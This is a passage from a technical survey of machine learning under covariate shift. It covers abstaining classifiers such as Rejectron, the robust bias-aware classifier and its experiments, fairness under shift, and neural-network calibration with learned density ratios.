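The interval class again provides an example, here with invented numbers. The source has 1,000 examples between 0 and 10, all negative, and h predicts negative everywhere. Of 1,000 target inputs, 700 are spread over the same range and 300 lie between 20 and 21. With ε at 5%, an interval that covers the cluster of 300 fits the source and disagrees with h on 30% of the target, so Rejectron rejects the cluster. Within the original range, a rule that fits the source can predict positive only between two neighbouring source examples. If no such gap contains more than eight target inputs, no remaining rule disagrees with h on the 50 inputs needed for another rejection. Rejectron then stops and predicts negative for the other 700.

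The error rate on the batch can't exceed ε. If h were wrong on more than that fraction of the accepted inputs, the true rule would fit the source and disagree with h often enough for another round, so the algorithm would not have stopped. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the target inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. Rejectron never rejects a source example it was trained on, and it seldom rejects new source examples because they come from the same distribution.

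For n source examples, n target inputs and a class of VC dimension d (the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way), Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ 2ε* and source rejections ≤ ε*, where ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

The target error here is the share of all target inputs that the learner answers wrongly. For intervals, which have a VC dimension of 2, the target error is at most 8.9% and the rejection rate on the source is at most 4.5% with 100,000 examples of each kind and δ at 5%. With 1,000 of each, the bound on the target error is 79%, which is too high to be useful, although the actual error may be far lower.

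The guarantee limits rejections on the source, even though the classifier will be used on the target, because no limit on target rejections could hold for every shift. A target made up entirely of unfamiliar inputs may call for rejecting them all. The target rejection rate is at most the source rejection rate plus the total variation distance, which is the share of the source's probability that would have to move to produce the target. If the importance weights are all below some limit, the target rejection rate is also at most that limit times the source rejection rate. For example, with weights of at most 8 and a source rejection rate of 4.5%, the target rejection rate would be at most 36%.

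Abstention thus avoids the impossibility results of Ben-David and colleagues, which apply to learners that must label everything. In their example of odd and even points, Rejectron would reject the whole target if the class contained both the rule that labels every point 0 and the rule that labels the even points 1. For a given batch, the guarantee also holds against an adversary who picks the target inputs after inspecting h. Repeating a single misclassified input thousands of times, for instance, creates the kind of concentrated disagreement that the algorithm searches for.

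Without a shift, the error rate of ordinary learning shrinks roughly like d/n. Here the rate is √(d/n), so halving it takes about four times as much data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this slower rate is unavoidable for some classes. For every d, there is a class and a pair of distributions for which any learner's expected target error and source rejection rate add up to at least a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled target inputs.

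They also ran a small test on handwritten letters. The classifiers learned eight lower-case letters, and half of each target set came from the training distribution. In one set, the other half consisted of upper-case versions of those letters, and an existing selective classifier, SelectiveNet, had an error rate of 0.8% while rejecting 46% of the inputs, most of them capitals. For the other half of the second set, an adversary found one misclassified example of each letter and repeated it 3,000 times with invisible changes to a single pixel. SelectiveNet, whose rule for abstaining is set without using the target inputs, misclassified these.

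Goldwasser and colleagues used a simplified version of their own method, which trains a second classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs and rejects those that look most like target inputs. At a suitable cut-off, its error rate and source rejection rate were low on both sets. However, the simplified version has the same problem as the robust classifier. If the inputs include a recording date, the second classifier can recognise every target input by its date, and the method will reject all of them. The full algorithm would reject inputs because of their date only if some rule in the class used the date to assign labels.

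### Choosing abstentions at a fixed cost

Rejectron requires the user to choose ε, but many users find it easier to say how much an abstention costs. A hospital might know the price of a second opinion, for example. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, give each error a cost of 1 and each abstention a fixed cost α. (OOD stands for "out-of-distribution".) Their method is the counterpart of Liu and Ziebart's game for learners that may abstain. It fits a classifier h to the source, and then chooses the probability aᵢ of abstaining on each target input xᵢ to minimise

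max over g in the version space of (1/n) Σᵢ [α aᵢ + (1 − aᵢ) × (1 if g(xᵢ) ≠ h(xᵢ), otherwise 0)].

The adversary chooses g, the worst labelling that fits the source. Every term in the expression is known, so the learner can compute the worst-case loss of any set of abstentions before making them.

Suppose that α is 0.1 in the interval example, where 300 of the 1,000 target inputs form a cluster outside the source's range.

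| Policy | Abstentions | Most errors possible | Worst-case total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0 | about 300 | about 300 |
| Abstain wherever fitting rules disagree | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Abstain on the cluster only | 300 | 8 | 38 |

All 700 inputs in the familiar range are in dispute, but no single interval can make h wrong on more than eight of them. Abstaining on all 700 would add 70 to the loss and prevent at most eight errors. The method looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case loss, which is 38, or slightly less if it also helps to abstain on some inputs in the most crowded gaps.

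For noise-free classification, Kalai and Kanade prove that the expected cost per target input is at most

α × (total variation distance between source and target) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

Suppose a learner could identify which target inputs came from outside the source distribution. It could abstain on those and answer the rest, where ordinary learning theory limits how often any two rules that fit the training data can disagree. The real learner can't identify those inputs, but it chooses the abstentions that minimise its worst-case loss. Abstaining on exactly those inputs is one of its options, so its worst-case loss can't be higher than the hypothetical learner's.

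In the interval example, the total variation distance is 0.3, so the bound is 0.03 + 0.046, or 7.6% of the loss from getting every input wrong. The actual worst case in the table is 3.8%.

With 100,000 examples, the second term falls to 0.07%, far below the 8.9% and 4.5% that Rejectron guarantees. This does not contradict the lower bound of Goldwasser and colleagues, because their bound applies to target errors plus source rejections, while Kalai and Kanade count only losses on the target. Their faster rate applies to the average over many samples. A bound that holds with high probability for a single batch must include an extra term of order α/√n.

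The total variation distance can overstate the need to abstain. If the source is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target between 0 and ½, the distance is 0.5, yet any classifier's target error is at most twice its source error. Kalai and Kanade therefore prove a sharper bound that holds for every k of at least 1:

α × Σ max(t(x) − k s(x), 0) + k × 2d log₂(3n)/n.

When no importance weight is above k, the first term is zero. The shift then increases the ordinary error bound by at most a factor of k, and the same algorithm achieves this bound without knowing k or either density.

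This is a considerable advantage over the robust classifier, which needs the density ratio at every input. But the learner must assume that the true rule belongs to a given class, while Liu and Ziebart's guarantee only requires the true labelling to match certain source averages. Their classifier also produces probabilities, whereas an abstention does not indicate which label is more likely.

Kalai and Kanade warn that a system may abstain more often on people from groups that are rare in the source distribution, which can be unfair even if it reduces errors. They write that abstention should not be an excuse for failing to collect representative data.

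### Noisy labels

With noisy labels, there may be no rule that fits every source example, which leaves the version space empty. A learner can instead keep all the rules that fit nearly as well as the best one, but this requires choosing how much misfit to tolerate.

*Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) showed that, without covariate shift, a learner can match the best rule in its class on the inputs it answers, under a condition on how the errors of different rules vary. The rejected region shrinks as the sample grows, at a rate that depends on how widely the near-best rules disagree. However, the best rule in the class may itself make many errors.

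Shift makes noise more damaging. Suppose some rule in the class has an error rate of at most η on both source and target. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can then guarantee that its target error and source rejection rate are both below √(η/8), and that Rejectron comes close to this limit. The limit rises from 3.5% when η is 1% to 16% when η is 20%, so the method offers least when even the best rule is unreliable.

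The results are better if the noise only flips labels at random, with a probability that can vary between inputs but stays below some limit η under one half. Rejectron then achieves its usual kind of guarantee with additional source examples, whose number is of order

d n² / (δ² (1 − 2η)²).

For intervals with n = 1,000, η = 20% and δ = 10%, this is about 560 million examples, before constants and logarithmic factors.

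Kalai and Kanade allow noisy labels in linear regression, where the learner predicts a number. The adversary can choose any linear function whose predictions on the source are close to those of the best fit, and the loss of a prediction is its squared distance from the true average label. The bound has the same shift term as before, but the sampling term shrinks only like log(n)/√n.

### Computational cost and testable learning

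Both abstention algorithms must find the rule that fits the source and disagrees most with h on the target. For classification, Goldwasser and colleagues turn this search into ordinary training. They build an artificial dataset in which each source example appears n + 1 times with its label from h, and each target input still accepted appears once with the opposite label. Because of the repetitions, a single disagreement with h on the source adds more errors than agreeing with h on every accepted target input. Minimizing errors on this dataset therefore finds the required rule.

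Kalai and Kanade use the same trick, with weights that depend on the current abstention probabilities. The number of training runs grows only polynomially with n, but each run must find the rule with the fewest errors on data that perhaps no rule fits perfectly. This problem is NP-hard even for simple classes such as disjunctions ("positive if any of these features is present"), so no known method solves every case quickly. Wiener and El-Yaniv faced the same problem and used a heuristic approximation. Neural-network methods based on disagreement also replace the exact search with ordinary training, so they lose the guarantee.

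In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) changed the task to make efficient algorithms possible. Their learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and runs a test on them before it offers a classifier. If the test passes, then with high probability the classifier has low error on the target. A test that always failed would satisfy this condition, so the definition also requires the test to pass with high probability when source and target inputs have the same distribution.

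The learner can therefore certify a classifier without target labels and without assuming in advance that the shift is small. Klivans and colleagues extend the approach to cases where no rule in the class is perfect, and prove that their error guarantees are the best possible up to constant factors. When a test fails, the classifier may still be accurate, but the learner can't certify it. The test also passes or fails the target as a whole. In the interval example, the cluster of 300 unfamiliar inputs could make the test fail and leave the user with no certified answers, while Rejectron would still answer the other 700.

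## Experiments on small datasets with artificial shifts

Scoring a prediction requires the target labels, which a real user lacks, so researchers start from a fully labelled dataset. They draw a source sample that favours some inputs over others and a target sample that doesn't, train on the source, and use the target labels only to score the predictions.

Suppose the dataset describes mushrooms, and the source sample favours brown caps. If the selection depends only on recorded inputs, a mushroom of a given description is equally likely to be poisonous in the source and in the target. The covariate shift assumption then holds by construction, so a change in the labelling can't explain a method's poor performance.

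These experiments can't show how often the covariate shift assumption holds in practice, or whether real shifts resemble the artificial ones. Repeating an experiment on fifty random samples from one dataset of a few thousand mushrooms shows how much the result depends on the sample, but it doesn't answer either question.

### The first test of the RBA classifier

In 2014 Liu and Ziebart tested their classifier on four datasets from the UCI repository, a standard public collection. Where necessary, they merged classes so that each task had only two labels.

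| Dataset | Inputs | Examples | Task | Robust classifier | Logistic regression and importance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 22 | 8,124 | Edible or poisonous | Better than 1 bit | Worse than 1 bit |
| Car | 6 | 1,728 | Acceptable or not | Better than 1 bit | Worse than 1 bit |
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 958 | Has X won? | Better than 1 bit | Worse than 1 bit |
| Nursery | 8 | 12,960 | Recommended or not | Better than 1 bit | Better than the robust classifier |

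Each source sample was drawn using its own random sampling weights, which made some examples much more likely to be drawn than others. The target sample was unbiased. Log loss on the target was averaged over 50 repetitions per dataset. Many source samples contained mostly one label, because they came from a narrow part of the input space.

All three methods used the same features, the label times each input and the label times each input's square. The robust classifier's loss was below the 1 bit of a fifty-fifty prediction on all four datasets, and the difference was statistically significant. On the first three, the other two methods had losses significantly above 1 bit, and their results usually varied more from sample to sample. On some of the 50 Car samples, importance weighting predicted better than the robust classifier, but on many others its loss was much higher.

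A loss of one bit is easy to beat. If 70% of the target labels are the same, a predictor that doesn't use the inputs and always assigns that label a probability of 70% has a loss of 0.88 bits. The experiment is stronger evidence that the other methods can be harmful than that the robust classifier is informative.

Liu and Ziebart explain the Nursery result by saying that the patterns the other two methods assume tended to hold in both source and target. For example, if a single input determined the label everywhere, logistic regression could learn that rule from a biased sample and apply it correctly elsewhere. The robust classifier would still make uncertain predictions wherever source data were sparse. But a user with only source labels and target inputs could not have been sure that Nursery was the dataset on which to trust the extrapolation.

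Liu and Ziebart also helped the robust classifier by estimating the source and target densities partly from the sampling weights they had generated, which someone facing a real shift would not know. They also limited the density ratios to reduce the effect of estimation errors.

### The penalty that nobody can tune

Liu and Ziebart report that logistic regression and importance weighting often had extremely high loss in this experiment without heavy regularisation. The robust classifier needed only a mild penalty, which Liu and Ziebart matched to the sampling error in the source averages.

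With a large enough penalty, any of the three methods predicts fifty-fifty and has a loss of 1 bit. Logistic regression's losses above 1 bit on Mushroom, Car and Tic-tac-toe therefore show that its penalty was still too light for those datasets, not that it has to do worse than guessing. On Nursery, a penalty heavy enough to avoid such losses on the other three could have destroyed useful predictions.

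Finding the right penalty requires target labels. Liu and Ziebart had those labels for scoring and could see that light penalties led to very high losses. A user would have to choose the penalty without them, so the rival methods probably did better in this comparison than they would in practice. The comparison supports the fairly specific claim that the density ratio gives the robust classifier a tolerable level of caution when there is no way to tune that level.

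### Kernels and the price of confidence

In 2017 Liu and colleagues tested the kernel version, which adds many features at once, on six tasks, with 20 experiments per task. Each experiment used 200 source and 200 target examples, or 2,000 of each for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For Abalone, a set of shellfish measurements, the source examples were infants and the target examples were adults. For MNIST they added noise to the target images. In the table, "best rival" is the lowest loss from logistic regression or importance weighting, each run with and without a kernel.

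| Task (number of labels) | Uniform guess (bits) | Robust (bits) | Kernel robust (bits) | Best rival (bits) | Accuracy, kernel robust | Accuracy, kernel logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle (4) | 2.00 | 1.94 | 1.92 | 4.94 | 38% | 37% |
| Segment (7) | 2.81 | 2.55 | 2.53 | 4.01 | 71% | 70% |
| Sat (7) | 2.81 | 2.57 | 2.44 | 8.95 | 33% | 30% |
| Abalone (3) | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.58 | 2.09 | 46% | 43% |
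| MNIST, 7 or 9 (2) | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 87% | 85% |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 (2) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 88% | 86% |

The kernel robust classifier had the lowest loss on every task, but on Vehicle and Abalone it barely improved on a uniform guess, and on both digit tasks the next-best method's loss was within 0.02 bits of its own. On the other tasks, most of its advantage came from avoiding confident mistakes, since its accuracy was only one to three percentage points higher than kernel logistic regression's.

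On the Segment dataset, kernel logistic regression and the kernel robust classifier were right about equally often, but logistic regression had a log loss of 9.62 bits per example and the robust classifier 2.53. The robust classifier was too cautious. A predictor that chose the same labels, always gave its choice a probability of 71% and split the rest evenly among the other six labels would have had a log loss of only 1.62 bits. Finding the 71% figure requires target labels, but the comparison shows that a safe prediction can be far from calibrated.

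The table compares the robust classifier with methods whose tuning had failed, so their worst losses are hard to take at face value. On Sat, kernel logistic regression lost 205 bits per example, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of about one in 10⁶². Liu and colleagues chose its penalty by ordinary cross-validation on the source data, from five values no larger than 1, and they acknowledge that this procedure is incorrect under covariate shift. A much heavier penalty would have reduced the loss to around 2.81 bits. The tuning failure is realistic, but a cautious practitioner who distrusted cross-validation could have avoided much of it with a heavy default penalty.

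Liu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the source and target distributions overlapped closely and 10% of the labels were noise. As the sample grew from 100 to 300 examples, the kernel robust classifier improved steadily in both log loss and accuracy, while the results of kernel importance weighting still varied widely between runs.

### Feature views, and a loss above the limit

The same year, Liu and Ziebart tested feature views, which let the modeller assume that some variables carry over to the target. They drew 100 source and 100 target examples from each of four UCI datasets and repeated this 30 times. They also used 500 source and 500 target documents in six categories, with each document machine-translated into several languages. One pairing used the English and French versions as the source and the German and French versions as the target. The last row gives the range over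 four such pairings, and all losses are in bits.

| Dataset (number of labels) | Uniform guess | Robust | Robust with feature views | Logistic regression | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed (3) | 1.58 | 1.11 | 1.04 | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| Vertebral (3) | 1.58 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Vehicle (4) | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.68 | 2.82 | 2.59 |
| Spam (2) | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 1.98 | 0.97 |
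| Documents (6) | 2.58 | 2.38–2.54 | 1.69–1.96 | 6.53–12.72 | 6.15–10.39 |

Feature views lowered the average loss in every row, although Liu and Ziebart call the difference on Seed insignificant. The gain was largest where the plain robust classifier's predictions had been nearly uniform or wrong. On Vertebral, as on Nursery, the plain robust classifier did slightly worse than logistic regression.

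The document data may not fully satisfy the covariate shift assumption. When German text replaces English text, the features computed from it need not mean the same thing, so the relationship between the inputs and the category can change. The features from the French versions kept their meaning in both source and target, which gave an obvious advantage to a method that could rely on them. The experiment shows how well feature views can work when the modeller, or a test on the inputs, picks out the right variables.

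The Spam result fits the theory least well. Because the dataset has two labels, the guaranteed limit on the robust classifier's loss is at most 1 bit. Its actual loss was 1.80 bits, so it was overconfident by at least 0.8 bits.

The way these experiments created the shift suggests a cause. Liu and Ziebart first divided each dataset into a source portion and a target portion according to one variable, and then sampled within each portion. Liu and colleagues did the same for Vehicle, Segment and Sat, splitting at the variable's mean. If that variable is among the inputs, no target input can occur in the source, so every target input has a density ratio of zero. The exact robust classifier would then give a uniform prediction for the whole target and lose exactly 1 bit on Spam. (If the variable is not among the inputs, source and target can overlap, but covariate shift may fail.)

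Both papers estimated the density ratios with a logistic regression trained to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. These estimates are never exactly zero. With a strict split, any gain the robust classifier made over a uniform guess came from this imprecision, which let patterns in the source carry over to nearby target inputs. This helped on Segment and Sat, but on Spam, with 57 input features and 100 source examples, it led to a loss well above that of uniform guessing. The experiments therefore test the classifier and the ratio estimator together.

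### Tests that count only mistakes

Several experiments measure accuracy, which depends only on the label a method chooses, so these results provide little evidence about whether the robust classifier's confidence was appropriate.

In their 2017 paper, Liu and Ziebart also tested the version that minimises worst-case mistakes instead of log loss. Its accuracy was 83.4% on Seed, 82.3% on Vertebral, 54.7% on Vehicle and 75.7% on Spam. The same adversarial method without the density ratio got 82.0%, 80.5%, 53.5% and 71.1%, so accounting for the shift added between 1.2 and 4.6 percentage points. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates labels by the widest gap, got 82.0%, 74.8%, 49.7% and 72.4%. Its importance-weighted version scored the same on all four datasets, so the weights apparently made no difference and this was a weak test of importance weighting.

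Segovia-Martín and colleagues reported the least favourable results for the RBA classifier in 2023, when they compared it with their double-weighting method and four ways of weighting source examples. They created shifts in four datasets by sampling according to whether a variable was above its median, with a probability of 0.7 for the source and 0.3 for the target. These shifts were fairly mild, with importance weights of up to about 2.3. They also used five tasks from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, with source and target taken from different periods. In total, they tested 21 scenarios, each with 100 random partitions.

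Double weighting had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 17 of the 21 scenarios. The RBA classifier was best in none. Its error was lower than that of plain importance weighting in 11 scenarios, higher in eight and the same in two. These results give little reason to prefer RBA to plain importance weighting, or the reverse, when the shift is mild and only mistakes count.

The largest differences were on the newsgroup tasks, where double weighting had error rates of 11% to 22%, compared with 34% to 43% for the other methods. Segovia-Martín and colleagues attribute this gap to the double weights, but the weights may not account for all of it because they also set the penalties differently. They tuned a single regularisation parameter for the existing methods and calculated a separate slack for each feature in their own.

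A simulation isolates the effect of the weights better, because every method received the exact densities. The inputs formed two clusters, and Segovia-Martín and colleagues varied each cluster's share of source and target. The RBA classifier did poorly when the source was split almost evenly and 95% of the target lay in one cluster. The other cluster had a source-to-target density ratio of 11, so the classifier placed most of its confidence there. Importance weighting did poorly when only 5% of the source lay in a cluster that made up 55% of the target. Double weighting handled both of these shifts.

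### Fairness when the population changes

A lender may want its predictions to be equally good for men and women. One common standard, equalised opportunity, requires the classifier to approve the same share of the men who would repay a loan as of the women who would. A classifier that meets this standard on the source can violate it on the target, and the lender can't check, because it doesn't know which of the new applicants would repay.

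In *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020) let the adversary supply the missing labels. The predictor minimises its worst-case log loss plus a penalty for the gap between the groups, with that gap calculated as if the adversary's labels were true. The adversary has to match the source averages and the ordinary RBA classifier's estimate of how many people in each target group have the favourable label. The algorithm then adjusts the penalty's weight until the gap under the adversary's labels is zero. With the penalty included, the predictor and the adversary no longer end up with the same probabilities.

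They tested the method on four datasets: COMPAS (whether a defendant will reoffend), German (credit risk), Drug (drug use) and Arrhythmia (heart rhythm disorders). The protected attribute was race in COMPAS and Drug and gender in the other two. They sampled along the direction in which the inputs vary most, at three strengths of shift, with ten random samples for each. The strongest shift moved the centre of the source distribution and cut its spread to a third. They compared the method with six others, including the plain RBA classifier and a fair logistic regression with and without importance weights.

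The new method had the smallest gap between groups in 10 of the 12 settings. In four of those, its error was also no higher than the best competitor's. On Arrhythmia, the smaller gap came with slightly more errors. On COMPAS, the larger shifts happened to favour fairness, so the penalty's weight stayed near zero and the plain RBA classifier did almost as well. A small gap is only useful if the error is also low, because a classifier that gives everyone the same answer has no gap.

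The results again depended on the density ratio, which Rezaei and colleagues estimated from only two summary dimensions of the inputs. On Drug, at the weaker shifts, both their method and the RBA classifier were very sensitive to the accuracy of this estimate. Two dimensions worked much better than one. They measured errors and gaps between groups but did not report log loss or calibration, so the study extends the method to a new goal without adding evidence about its uncertainty.

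### Who ran the tests

Most of this evidence comes from the method's developers. Liu, Ziebart or both co-wrote every comparison described here that includes the RBA classifier. The double-weighting paper comes closest to an outside test, since researchers in Bilbao led it and proposed a competing method, but Liu co-wrote it too. The results date from 2014 to 2023, and they compare the classifier mostly with logistic regression and its weighted versions.

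*Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (Du and Wu, 2021) cites the RBA classifier but tests a related approach instead. Its adversary changes the probability that each person entered the source sample, not the labels. From Adult, a census dataset used to predict income, Du and Wu created a source sample that over-represented people with at least ten years of education. Logistic regression trained on that sample was right 78.8% of the time on the target, compared with 81.3% when trained on an unbiased sample. The robust reweighting method of Wen, Yu and Greiner, which ignores fairness, reached 80.5%, recovering most of the loss.

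Du and Wu's method was 78.2% accurate, but it cut the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions from 12.3 percentage points to 4.2. On a Dutch census dataset, it was slightly more accurate than ordinary logistic regression, at 69.1% against 68.2%, and reduced the difference from 10.1 points to 4.1. These independent results support guarding against a worst case under covariate shift, but they concern accuracy and fairness, and don't show whether an adversary that chooses the labels produces better probabilities.

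## Experiments with neural networks on shifted images

Most of the UCI datasets have fewer than 60 inputs, while a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000. With that many inputs, the density ratio is far harder to estimate, and a weighted sum of raw pixels carries little information about what a picture shows. Wang, Yu and colleagues used neural networks to deal with both problems in *Learning Calibrated Uncertainties for Domain Shift* (2020). Their co-author Liu had developed the RBA classifier with Ziebart.

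### A second network for the density ratio

An ordinary classification network turns an image into a list of numbers φ(x), the output of its last hidden layer, and gives each label y a score θ_y·φ(x). Wang and colleagues multiply every score by the density ratio before converting the scores to probabilities:

q(y|x) ∝ exp(r(x) θ_y·φ(x)).

This is the RBA formula, except that the network learns the features from the data.

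The ratio comes from a second network, which learns to tell source images from target images. If it trains on equal numbers of each, Bayes' rule gives

r(x) = P(source | x) / P(target | x).

An image to which the second network assigns an 80% probability of coming from the target has a ratio of 0.25. Computing the ratio this way avoids modeling the density of images, which is much harder than classifying them. But the ratio is very sensitive to small errors when the probability is close to 100%. It falls from 0.010 to 0.001 as the probability rises from 99% to 99.9%.

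Liu and Ziebart estimated the ratio first and then fitted the classifier, whereas Wang and colleagues train the classifier and a ratio-estimating network together. The classifier learns from labelled source images, using the same gradient as the RBA classifier. The ratio-estimating network learns partly from its errors in distinguishing source from target images and partly from the classifier's estimated loss on the target.

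The method also adds a penalty on confident labels, with a strength κ between 0 and 1. During training, the penalty pulls the correct label's score towards 1. At prediction time, the formula simplifies to dividing every score by 1 + κ. This is a mild form of temperature scaling, a standard calibration method that divides all scores by a single number, the temperature. The density ratio r(x) gives each image its own temperature, 1/r(x).

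### Calibration and accuracy

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three collections of images. Office31 has 31 kinds of office object in shop pictures, webcam images and camera photographs. Office-Home has 65 kinds of object in styles ranging from clip art to photographs. VisDA has 12 kinds of object, with computer renderings as the source and photographs as the target.

They measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. An uninformative predictor can still have a low calibration error. For example, a network that is right 55% of the time and always reports 55% confidence has an error of zero. So they also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome (1 for the correct label, 0 for the others).

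An earlier version of the paper, *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift* (2020), gives these results for VisDA:

| Method | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.58% | 55.04% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on target labels | 2.14% | 77.07% |
| Worst-case method | 2.15% | 62.84% |

The worst-case method removed more than three-quarters of the calibration error without using any target labels, and did as well as a temperature fitted with those labels. But temperature scaling never changes which label has the highest score, so it can't have raised accuracy from 55% to 77%. Either Wang and colleagues scaled a different network or one of the figures is wrong.

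The worst-case method reportedly had better Brier scores than ordinary training on all three collections, but the scores appear only in graphs. The graphs omit temperature scaling because its Brier scores were much larger. Such large scores are also odd, since softening an overconfident network's predictions with a well-chosen temperature should normally lower the Brier score. The worst-case method tended to be underconfident.

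The largest improvement was on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet, which is a standard image collection with 1,000 labels. Wang and colleagues grouped the test images by the share of people who had recognised the labelled object. The last column gives the average density ratio that their method learned with the same kind of network.

| Share of people who recognised the object | Error, ordinary training | Error, temperature scaling | Error, worst-case method | Average ratio |
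|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 26.9% | 26.2% | 1.3% | 0.686 |
| 20–40% | 18.2% | 17.5% | 0.4% | 0.693 |
| 40–60% | 13.4% | 12.8% | 0.1% | 0.692 |
| 60–80% | 6.7% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.692 |
| 80–100% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0.693 |

The density ratio is unlikely to explain this improvement. The ordinary network's calibration error is eight times as large on the hardest images as on the easiest, but the average ratio differs by only 1% between the two groups. A nearly constant ratio of 0.69 works like a single temperature of about 1.45. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.5 for the temperature-scaling baseline, and it lowered the error by only 0.7 percentage points. The ratios may vary more between individual images than these averages show, and the published results don't isolate what produced the gain.

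### When the second network is too accurate

A person can tell a VisDA rendering from a photograph at a glance, and a network can learn to do the same. Once it does, every target photograph has a density ratio close to zero. Suppose the leading label scores 8 higher than each of the other eleven. With a ratio of 1, the classifier gives that label a probability of 99.6%. With a ratio of 0.1 the probability is 17%, and with a ratio of 0.01 it is 9%, barely more than the 8.3% of a uniform guess. Training would flatten the predictions further, because the source images would have ratios of around 100 and the classifier could fit their labels with very small scores.

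According to the theory, a uniform prediction is correct on VisDA, because no method can guarantee a loss below log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits, when source and target don't overlap. The classifier can make confident predictions there only because its estimated ratios are wrong. The same was true of the UCI datasets that Liu and Ziebart split strictly by one variable.

Wang and colleagues report that the learned ratios mostly stay between 0.1 and 10, which they attribute to the training signal from the classifier. They also update the second network only once for every five classifier updates. They concede that weights trained this way "lose their original properties as density ratios".

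Their own figures confirm this. The average of the true ratio over the target is

Σ t(x) × [s(x)/t(x)],

which can't exceed 1, because it adds up source probabilities. On ImageNetV2, one network's ratios averaged about 2.07, and another's averaged between 2.6 and 4.1 depending on how hard the images were. If every ratio were too large by the same factor, θ would absorb the error. The more serious problem is that nothing ties the differences between images to the true densities.

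The joint training rule is one reason. The effect of a ratio on the target loss depends on the target labels, which are unknown. For the true density ratio, source averages can replace those labels, but the substitution fails for a ratio that is still changing. Wang and colleagues use it anyway, and the resulting gradient for the ratio at an image is proportional to

Σ_y q(y|x) θ_y·φ(x).

This is the average score under the classifier's own predictions. Adding 5 to every label's score for an image leaves the predictions unchanged but raises this average by 5. The second network therefore responds partly to a quantity that has no effect on the loss.

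Little of Liu and Ziebart's guarantee holds here. If the estimated ratio is wrong by different factors on different images, matching the source averages no longer makes the classifier's target loss equal its entropy, and the gap between them depends on target labels that nobody has checked. The network also fits its features to the same labels it uses to measure the feature averages, so the modeller can no longer rely on standard bounds on sampling error to decide how much slack to allow.

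A small ratio still limits the loss from a confident mistake. In the example with twelve labels, the loss from an error is 11.5 bits when the ratio is 1 and 3.7 bits when it is 0.1. But any method that lowers the scores has this benefit, whether or not it solves a worst-case problem.

An alternative is to change the features so that source and target overlap. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) uses importance weighting to calibrate predictions. Since weighting requires the two distributions to be close, the method also learns a feature map that brings them closer. Its predictions were better calibrated under covariate shift than those of the existing methods it was compared with.

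Overlap between source and target features can be misleading. A feature map could map photographs of buses to the same features as renderings of trucks, which would bring the density ratio close to 1 and make the classifier confidently wrong. The covariate shift assumption may hold for the images but fail for their features, because the map can discard information that determines the label.

### Training on the network's own predictions

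In self-training, a network labels target images, keeps the labels it is most confident about, and trains on them as if they were correct. Confident mistakes are especially harmful here because the network then learns from them. Wang and colleagues used their method to choose which labels to keep, treating each round of training as a new covariate shift problem.

On VisDA, this raised accuracy to 83.75%, compared with 78.1% for CRST, a self-training method that also discourages overconfidence. Starting from a better pretrained network improved both methods but shrank the gap to about one percentage point (85.25% against 84.21%). The gain was largest on images with low ratios, the ones a method of this kind should help with.

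Wang and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. The method did not improve on the baseline when they set every density ratio to 1 or when they switched off the confidence penalty, so the density ratio alone does not explain the improvement.

Covariate shift may not be the only change on VisDA. The number of source images per target image ranges from 1.42 to 4.23 across the twelve labels, so some objects are relatively more common in the target. Wang and colleagues tracked a rough measure of departure from covariate shift, which fell during self-training. They concede that the covariate shift assumption may not hold at the start, when the method chooses its first labels.

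In semi-supervised learning, a network trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. FixMatch, a popular method, labels a lightly altered copy of an image if the network is confident enough, then trains the network to give the same label to a heavily altered copy. Wang and colleagues replaced the network's usual confidence estimate with the one from their own method. They trained on labelled images from CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, and unlabelled ones from STL10, a similar set from another source. Accuracy on STL10 rose from 59.6% to 69.4% with 4,000 labels, and from 23.5% to 63.7% with 40.

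Only part of these gains came from better uncertainty. The robust version started from a network that FixMatch had already trained, and the choice of starting network alone made a difference of about five percentage points on STL10. The method also helped less when the shift was larger. Accuracy rose only from 26.5% to 31.0% when the shift was from MNIST digits to photographs of house numbers.

### Networks trained to disagree

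As with the recording date, a difference unrelated to the label, such as slightly sharper target photographs, can lower the density ratio and the classifier's confidence. Other methods look for rules that fit the source equally well but give different labels on the target. They use the idea behind Rejectron, but with trained networks in place of an exact search.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, illustrate the problem with source pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, where a rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background both fit the labels. Their method, DivDis, trains a network with two or more "heads", which share most of the network but give separate predictions. Training fits every head to the source labels, and an extra term in the objective encourages their predictions to differ on unlabelled target images.

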